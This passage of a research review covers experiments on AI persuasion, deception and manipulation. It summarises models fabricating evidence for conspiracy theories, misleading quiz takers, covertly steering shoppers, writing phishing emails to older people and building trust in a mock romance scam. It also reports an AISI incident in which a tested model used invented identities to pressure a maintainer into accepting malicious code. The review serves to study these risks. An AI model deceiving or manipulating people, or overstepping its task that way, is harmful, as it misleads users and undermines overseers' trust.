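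Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalised AI persuasion on Reddit users without their consent. In late 2024 and early 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Members award a "delta" to comments that change their view. For some posts, one model inferred the poster's traits from their posting history and another used those traits to write the reply. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that tailored comments earned deltas about as often as generic AI comments, and that both earned them several times as often as ordinary users' comments.

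The researchers randomly assigned the kind of AI comment each post received, so the first comparison is a fair test of tailoring, and its result agrees with the larger survey experiments. The comparison with ordinary users is much weaker evidence, because users choose which posts to answer and many write quick remarks without trying hard to persuade. Members also award deltas publicly, on a forum where they have asked to be challenged, and nobody measured their opinions before and after. In some comments the AI claimed an invented identity, such as that of a trauma counsellor, and these lies may partly explain the AI comments' success.

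### Does either ability grow with capability?

Models clearly infer more accurately when they have more text from the same person. It is harder to say whether more capable models also infer more accurately, because the forum study tested only two models and the chat-log scores come from one. In the experiment with participants' own conversations, some models understood people better than others, but the models differed in training as well as size.

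There is no sign so far that better models gain more from personal information. The conversation study included models from Qwen 0.5B to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and the benefit of personalisation was similarly small in each of its experiments. However, the researchers also changed the method of personalisation between experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model capability.

Newer models could still plausibly tailor messages better. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a person's full personality profile, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait without relating the traits to one another, so they used one trait at a time. A newer model could probably combine traits better, and might also ignore irrelevant details about a person. To find out whether this makes it more persuasive, researchers would have to give the same profiles to successive models and compare each model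 with and without them.

### What short experiments leave out

Participants in the conversation study talked to a model for about nine minutes, and the fullest profile was a short questionnaire and a paragraph of reasons. An assistant with memory could have stored details of someone's debts, illness and family quarrels, along with which arguments they had accepted or rejected. The record of arguments is likely to be more useful for persuading them than their age or party.

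Memory may also make a model more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that models often agree more with people when they have a record of earlier conversations. An agreeable model may earn trust that it could later use to persuade the user, but it may also stop challenging the user's opinions.

It is similarly uncertain whether a long relationship with an AI makes it more persuasive. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AI Security Institute studies that followed people over time as they used chatbots designed to seek a relationship with them. People wanted more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, and moderately relationship-seeking models created the strongest attachment. But people can be attached to an assistant without taking its advice on how to vote. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski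 and Kalla, in which a familiar assistant tried to influence people's politics, found little effect.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns messages that exploit a weakness, such as one that tells a lonely person their friends have abandoned them or offers a risky loan to someone in debt, rather than those that appeal to a preference, such as an advertisement that offers nightlife to an extravert. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, concluded that people are susceptible to exploitative influence after a randomised experiment in which 233 people made financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. But a sample of that size contains few people in serious distress, and an ethics board would not let researchers put such people at real risk.

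Averages can also hide harm of this kind. If personal information let a model move one person in 50 by an extra 21 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be about 0.4 pp, the same as in the conversation study. Hackenburg and Margetts found no differences by gender, education, party or religion, though tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than they persuaded younger people. None of these categories identifies who is lonely, frightened or in debt. To detect an effect confined to such people, researchers would have to measure those circumstances beforehand and recruit enough people in each.

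## How well do models succeed when they deceive people?

In experiments where persuaders argue for claims that researchers can show are false, models have misled people more effectively than paid human persuaders did. But true arguments have often worked better than false ones, and one of the newer models mostly refused to mislead anyone. Experiments on politics and products rarely measure deception, because a policy is not true or false.

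### Wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz for money. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others discussed each question online with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the partner should argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

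| Partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| The incorrect answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude outperformed the human persuaders by 3.5 percentage points (pp) when they argued for correct answers (interval 0.8 to 6.1) and by 10.3 pp when they argued for incorrect ones (5.9 to 14.8). But the 45.7% overstates how many people Claude deceived, because many of them would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. People who worked alone answered 70.2% correctly. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 pp from that level when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 pp when it argued for right ones. Human persuaders lowered or raised it by 7.8 pp. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, so their expected earnings rose and fell with their accuracy.

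In a follow-up with new participants, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points when steering people to wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 points when steering them to correct ones. On the question types used in both experiments, it deceived people somewhat more often than the earlier human persuaders had (34.7% against 28.2%), but was no better at steering them to correct answers. The comparison with humans is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments.

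Claude became less able to deceive people as the quiz went on. The share who followed its wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the human persuaders did as well at the end as at the start. On these trends, Claude's lead over the humans at deception shrank from about 17 points on the first question to 3 on the tenth. The share who followed Claude's correct advice did not fall significantly.

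People seem to have grown wary of Claude after noticing that it was misleading them. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after an experience in which they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. If these people had been more knowledgeable or sceptical to begin with, they should also have been harder for human partners to persuade, but Liu and colleagues found no such difference.

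It is less clear why Claude did better than the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. The researchers' analysis links about 1.5 points of Claude's lead to words that express total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". The extra length may have contributed more, but its estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek used words of certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

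### Conspiracy theories

Most people have little attachment to their answers to trivia questions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also instil false beliefs about the world. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for one was usually promoting a falsehood.

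The instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the third experiment, where they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently from the other models.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
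| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The experiments had no control group, so these figures are changes from before to after the conversation. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted with a model about something else.

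When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made hardly any difference. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as a version that researchers had retrained not to refuse. Although the average effects were similar, promotion made many people somewhat more inclined to believe a theory, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon one. Without safeguards, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it debunked a theory, but only 7% when it promoted one.

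Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, and they found the model less adversarial when it argued for a theory. They had picked theories they already partly believed, so arguments for one partly matched their existing views.

#### Correction and accuracy

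Corrections worked very well, though under close to ideal conditions. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second model rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. The correction came straight after the deception, and the second model had access to the whole conversation. Participants had also been told in writing that the first model might have used false information. Outside an experiment, someone who has been misled may never see a correction, or may see one from a source they distrust.

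Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely changed the effect of debunking. In about 15% of conversations, the model stopped arguing for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it still argued for the theory, but its effect was only about 7.6 points, 64% of what it had been. Together these give 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.3 points, close to the measured 4.6. By this rough calculation, about half of the drop came from weaker arguments and about half from conversations where the model stopped arguing for the theory, although Costello and colleagues put more weight on the latter.

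Even with the accuracy instruction, the model could still mislead people with facts by stressing suggestive details and leaving out the context that explained them, a tactic known as paltering. False claims were not essential to persuasion even without the instruction. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that telling Llama 405B to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately could therefore miss much of the deception.

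Like the other new models, GPT-5.2 was allowed to lie, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and openly declined in 16%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though Anthropic, Google and xAI had evidently not done so with the models tested.

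#### What people would share

Believing a theory more strongly did not make people much more willing to share it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 pp and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 pp. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 pp, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may hold back from posting claims they are unsure about because they worry about their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, though, because the researchers could not ethically have people publish falsehoods.

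### Does the truth have an advantage?

Many people hope that true claims are inherently easier to argue convincingly, since more good evidence supports them. If so, better persuaders would on balance make people better informed.

The quiz is consistent with this idea, even though Claude's deceptive advice lowered accuracy by more than its truthful advice raised it. People working alone got only 29.8% of answers wrong, so there were fewer mistakes to correct than correct answers to spoil. Truthful advice eliminated 12.2 of those 29.8 percentage points, or 41% of the errors, while deceptive advice spoiled 15.1 of the other 70.2 points, or 22% of the correct answers.

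A smaller experiment gives a similar result. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o then used sources to argue for an answer that the researchers had chosen at random, and people could question it before they decided again. The table compares how often arguments for correct and incorrect answers succeeded when the person's first answer differed from the one GPT-4o argued for.

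| Experiment and persuader | Wrong answers that truthful argument corrected | Right answers that false argument spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, paid humans | 26% | 11% |
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Quiz, DeepSeek v3 | 34% | 23% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 75% | 51% |

The quiz and COVID-19 figures are not comparable. The quiz figures are calculated relative to people who worked alone, while the COVID-19 figures count everyone who switched, including some who might have done so without any argument. Within each row, though, arguing for the truth clearly worked better than arguing for a falsehood. An experiment described earlier also found that AI persuaders succeeded more often with truths than with falsehoods, though the gap nearly closed in the final trials.

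GPT-4o was about as effective at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They were also more persuasive than false verdicts without an explanation, so explaining a falsehood can make it more credible.

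In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about scientific and technical developments that few had heard of, such as "mirror life". A single adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. Because people started close to 50% accuracy, their accuracy should have risen if arguments for the right answer had been more convincing. It went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

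The most plausible explanation is that the truth's advantage depends on what listeners already know and whether the persuader is allowed to make things up. Someone who vaguely remembers the right answer can resist a false argument for a wrong one. On an unfamiliar scientific subject, or a conspiracy theory they have never looked into, people have little to check the argument against. In the conspiracy experiments, the advantage returned when the researchers no longer allowed the model to make things up, even though the participants knew no more than before.

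People also judge better when they hear from both sides. An opponent can point out errors that a listener would miss. When two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%; with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues found that people with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser but only 8.6% with two. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. That still left more than two in five judgments wrong, and people who talk to a chatbot alone usually hear no opponent.

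Without help, people detect lies at a rate barely above chance, according to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026). The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude had an unusual advantage because they sometimes knew the answer and could catch its errors. Listeners would get no such warning from a persuader that lied only about things they could not check.

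### Convincing people that wrong work is right

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to deceive. Ordinary training could also teach a model to mislead without anyone intending it, because developers often reward replies that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this possibility with two small open models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained both with rewards meant to imitate human approval, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then gave people up to three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The training made people approve of the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers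 that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The trained models supported their wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that the judges tried. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

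Later work has cast doubt on whether normal training would have this effect. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, with full passages and a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign that the model was exploiting its reward.

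They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they examined the programming task only briefly. The original result still shows that a model can learn to fool people if its training rewards plausible answers and gives it no means of finding correct ones. That may happen in practice when a task is too hard for both the model and the people grading its answers. But the measured increases of 18 to 24 points are probably a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training.

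### Passing for human

A model can also deceive people about what it is. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports tests with five-minute text conversations. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that persona.

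This is a successful deception, but it does not show that the model could make people believe anything else. A model can also mislead people without passing for human, since the participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI. Passing for human might help a deceiver more over time. In the quiz, people followed Claude less after they had seen through its wrong advice, but they followed human partners as much as before.

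### Does deception improve with capability?

A newer model could deceive more people because it argues better, hides the deception better, or is more willing to deceive. The conspiracy experiments come closest to comparing how well different generations argue, since GPT-4o and the later models were given much the same task. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by an average of 20 points, compared with 12 for standard GPT-4o. When debunking the theories, they lowered belief by an average of 20 points, compared with 13. The newer models therefore seem to be more persuasive in general, with no additional improvement specific to deception.

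Even in this comparison, the groups and models differed in other ways. The researchers recruited the groups separately, and the people who met the newer models were about 12 years younger on average. The newer models came from other developers and wrote about twice as much per conversation. Longer replies could explain much of the gain, since Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's lead over expert humans mainly to how much information it delivers. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to successive models from one developer and had each model argue for the same falsehoods. Nobody has repeated the quiz across model generations either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 come from different companies and were tested with partly different questions.

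There is less evidence on concealment. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges picked GPT-4o as the human 21% of the time and GPT-4.5, a later model from the same developer, 36% of the time when neither was given a persona. This suggests that the later model was better at hiding what it was. The adversarial study tested how well a model hid falsehoods, but compared it with people rather than with older models. The model was better than people at rewriting deceptive statements to seem truthful, though it had to fool a trained classifier rather than a human listener.

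Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 still persuaded people when more than 80% of their supporting claims were false, which shows how little people notice false claims. It doesn't show that these models conceal falsehoods better than GPT-4o did, because GPT-4o made far fewer false claims for people to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, with half as many false claims as Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, which is another sign that a model gains little by lying more.

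Older comparisons rely mostly on tests without human targets. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies that a version of GPT-3 failed at even in simple scenarios. In a game where players have to find a killer among them, larger models playing the killer also avoided being caught more often when they played against smaller models. These results show that some ability to plan a deception emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the review notes that size, training data and post-training could each be responsible. In one game that did include people, a system built on GPT-4 won as often as humans did in the deceptive role. No weaker model played under the same conditions, so this result doesn't show whether success increases with capability.

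Models' willingness to deceive people has changed the most, though not always in the same direction. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models went from promoting conspiracies almost whenever someone asked to arguing against them most of the time. Belief in the conspiracies rose 11.9 points with GPT-4o and fell 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, mainly because of what the later model was willing to argue. How persuasive GPT-5.2 would be without its safeguards is unknown, and its refusals may not be permanent. Retraining removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards, and the retrained model still argued about as well as the standard one.

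## Can models get people to act, pay or give something away?

In the conspiracy experiments, talking to a model strengthened people's belief in a theory but made them hardly more willing to share it. A persuader could also change what people do without changing their opinions, for example by getting someone who has long favoured protecting old trees to sign their first petition about it. Acting can require time, money or giving out one's name, while rating a statement does not. A shift of ten points on an opinion scale is therefore weak evidence of how many people will act differently.

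Several experiments now measure behaviour directly. Models have persuaded people to donate money, sign real petitions and choose advertised products, though the stakes were rarely more than a pound or two. Experiments on fraud are smaller and harder to interpret.

### Donations

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans in four experiments, the last of which tested fundraising. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity in text conversations that typically lasted ten minutes. The experiment included 2,888 people, including a control group that received no appeal.

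Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus (interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), or about 7p. Claude persuaded six more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did. Even if those six had each given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 points of Claude's 14.7-point lead, so most of the lead came from larger gifts.

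It is less clear why Claude did so well. The researchers had told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven tactics they were asked about. The gap was largest for helping them form a concrete plan to act. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings on everything. The experiment also did not test a version of Claude slowed to human speed, so its lead may depend on fast typing, as AI's lead in changing opinions seems to. Claude was the only model in the experiment, so the result does not show whether newer models raise more money than older ones.

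### Petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Each person talked to a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The control group talked about something neutral, such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition form and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it.

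The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for a short conversation. However, people in the control group had heard nothing about the cause before they decided, so part of the effect may come from simply learning about the petition, and a leaflet might have won some of the same signatures.

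The models had less effect on donations. In the first experiment, people in the treatment group gave the organisation 4.9 pp more of their study bonus, or about 8p. This was less than a quarter of the 21.3 pp increase that Claude achieved for Save the Children. The difference doesn't show progress between model generations, because the models in the petition experiments were trying to win a signature, and donations were a side effect. The treatment group also clicked a button slightly more often to earn money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition.

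#### Changing minds and prompting action

The researchers also measured how much each version of the conversation changed people's support for the petition. The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

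These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 data points, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight the range is wider. Random error in each measured effect also tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The figures don't describe individuals either, so people whose opinions changed may well have been more likely to sign than those whose opinions did not.

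The results for particular strategies are stronger evidence. In earlier experiments, telling a model to supply facts about the issue had changed opinions most. In the first petition experiment, this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but signatures rose by about the same amount either way (12 and 13 pp). In the second, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at winning signatures, which it raised by 16.2 pp. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 pp, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised them by 20.6 pp. A model free to combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 pp.

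A likely explanation is that the models were persuading different people in each case. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, since their views could shift the most, while signatures increased mostly among existing supporters. More facts add little for someone who already agrees, but a request that is hard to put off may be enough to make them act.

Nearly all the other evidence on scaling measures opinions. If larger models change opinions more because they supply more and better information, the same improvement may do little to help them prompt action. An evaluator who chose the best strategy by its effect on opinions would also have underestimated by about a third how many signatures a model could get.

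### Products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue of Kindle titles, and participants could then receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

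The last column of the table shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored, on average. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
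| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the model to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points (pp), which was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be as much as 12 pp, so labels may help somewhat, but most people given them still chose a sponsored book.

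The models described sponsored books enthusiastically and talked down the alternatives, either by attaching more caveats to them or by describing them in a few flat phrases. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these differences could not reflect the quality of the books. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model disparaged the alternatives more, but this is only an association because the researchers did not randomize the tactics. The models rarely made things up, so a check for false statements would have missed most of the steering.

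After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction, because people who had been steered valued their choice as much as anyone else did. Another possibility is that many people were nearly indifferent between the books. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, and people are easy to persuade when they value both options at less than a dollar.

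The experiment therefore shows that a model can change which product people choose, but not that it can make them spend more. If people who chose sponsored books kept them at the average rate of about a third, roughly 20% of people using the persuasive chatbot would have chosen and kept one, compared with 7% of those using the search page. That would benefit an advertiser even though total demand for books had not changed. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

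### Phishing

Fraudsters use many of the same skills as fundraisers and salespeople, but they need their target to believe something false. In phishing, they send a message posing as a trustworthy source to get a click, a password or a payment. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. One was a retired physician, aged 85, whose bank had recently declined a payment they tried to make in a real scam.

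With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 18%. No group received human-written emails, so the experiment shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than human-written phishing. Victims would also have to take several more steps after clicking a link before they lost money. On the other hand, Heiding and Lermen suspect that their volunteers were more careful than usual, because they knew they were in a study and received several messages within a few days.

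The results are not enough to rank the models either. The 91 emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks and the 83 from Grok got 3, while the 40 from DeepSeek models and the 33 from GPT models got none. These are too few clicks to tell whether the differences come from the model or the choice of story, and the models had different numbers of attempts.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports a larger test of spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person). Participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages and chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases. The messages had four levels of personalisation, and participants rated those at the highest level 7.6 points more convincing on a 100-point scale than those at the lowest. Each additional level raised the odds of choosing to open the link by about 28%. If 30% of people would choose to open the link in the least personalised version, 47%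 would do so in the most personalised.

Personalisation thus seems to help more here than in politics, where it added less than half a point. In a policy argument, a correct detail about the reader can at best help the model choose what to say, but in a phishing message it can also make the sender seem genuine.

But these participants were only saying what they would do. Heiding and Lermen's volunteers, who received messages in their own inboxes, clicked on about 4.5% of them. The groups and messages differed too much to attribute the gap to any single cause. Still, someone asked to judge a message has to read it, while most people skim or ignore much of their email. Stated intentions are a poor basis for estimating how many people a fraudster would deceive.

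### Trust-building in romance scams

In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks gaining someone's affection before bringing up money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the friendly stage of such a scam, without the romance, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For a week, 22 people texted two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participants to install a harmless app.

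Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% (about ten people) installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% (about four people) for the human. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have found one more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably have done better.

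Even so, unlike in the shorter experiments, the AI kept up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect they were talking to a machine, and many of them then did as it asked. Participants also sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages, which may be a cause of their trust as well as a result of it. The experiment does not show whether the same people would have sent it money.

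### An attempt that nobody requested

In all of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade. In July 2026, a model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing pressured a real person without being told to. The model had internet access and was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

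The incident shows that a model can turn to deceiving people as a means to another goal, but the attempt failed, so it is not evidence that such deception works. It also cannot be used to estimate how often models behave this way. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents acting outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, but most of those actions belonged to one connected series. AISI had also switched off some safeguards, and in some runs a faulty task description led the model to treat success within the rules as impossible. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its later overview of its research on influence lists the incident among several examples that illustrate a risk without showing how effective AI influence is.

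### Better at getting action, or cheaper?

None of these experiments shows that behavioural success rises with capability. The second petition experiment comes closest to a fair test, because the researchers randomly assigned people to two older models, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, or two newer ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results were broadly similar across the four. In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a difference of nearly 15 percentage points between two models. All five were also recent, so even a precise result would have been little evidence of how success changes over time.

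The effect on signatures rose from 12.8 to 19.7 pp between the two petition experiments, but this doesn't necessarily show that models improved, because the researchers also changed the instructions and replaced two of the petitions. For the factual strategy, which both experiments used, the effect rose from about 12 to 16 pp, a little over half of the overall increase. The different petitions, or chance, could account for that. Newer models may well be better at getting people to act, but nobody has yet tested this by having several generations of models make the same request, with participants giving up something of value if they agree.

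There is clearer evidence that persuasive messages are becoming faster to produce. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that models can produce personalised messages 96% faster than people can. Suppose a fraudster has time to write 1,000 messages by hand, and 4.5% of them, or 45, get a click. If each message took 96% less time, the fraudster could send 25,000 and get 1,125 clicks at the same click rate. Making the original 1,000 messages more persuasive could produce at most 1,000 clicks.

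Writing is only part of the work, however. Fraudsters also have to get past spam filters and turn clicks into payments. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside romance-scam operations. In one operation of about 300 staff, 87% worked on the early conversations, which a language model could plausibly take over. But insiders said cost was still the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers cost the gangs less than the models would. That obstacle may disappear as model prices fall, even if models become no more persuasive.

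Honest campaigns face a different limit, which is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to have the conversation, so they suggest that getting people's attention may be the main bottleneck for changing behaviour with AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence outside experiments.

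### How far small stakes can take us

These experiments used small sums provided by the researchers. Giving away 21p of an unexpected pound is unlike giving up a month's wages. People facing a large payment have more reason to wait, check the facts or ask a relative, which gives a persuader's influence time to fade. In the fundraising experiment, the effect was no longer detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

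The first petition experiment varied the bonus at random from 50p to £4, which gives limited evidence on how persuasion changes as stakes rise. People with £2 or £4 gave about 12p more than the control group. That is around 4% of the average £3 they had, not far below the 4.9 percentage points for everyone. The effect did not shrink much with larger bonuses, but even £4 is a small sum.

How well these trials predict real decisions depends on the behaviour. A £1 donation is a poor guide to whether a model could persuade someone to leave their house to a charity. For a petition or an inexpensive purchase, the experiment is close to the real decision. Fraud often begins with an equally small act, such as clicking a link or installing an app, but the large loss comes after further steps that none of these trials measured.

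## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside experiments?

Researchers measured nearly all the effects described so far in paid participants, within minutes of a conversation. About a third to two-fifths of the change in political opinion remained after a month, and about a seventh after five to ten months. Large effects are hard to find outside experiments. In the best field test so far, eight weeks of covert argument by an everyday assistant changed people's views about a tenth as much as one open conversation did.

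### What remains after weeks and months

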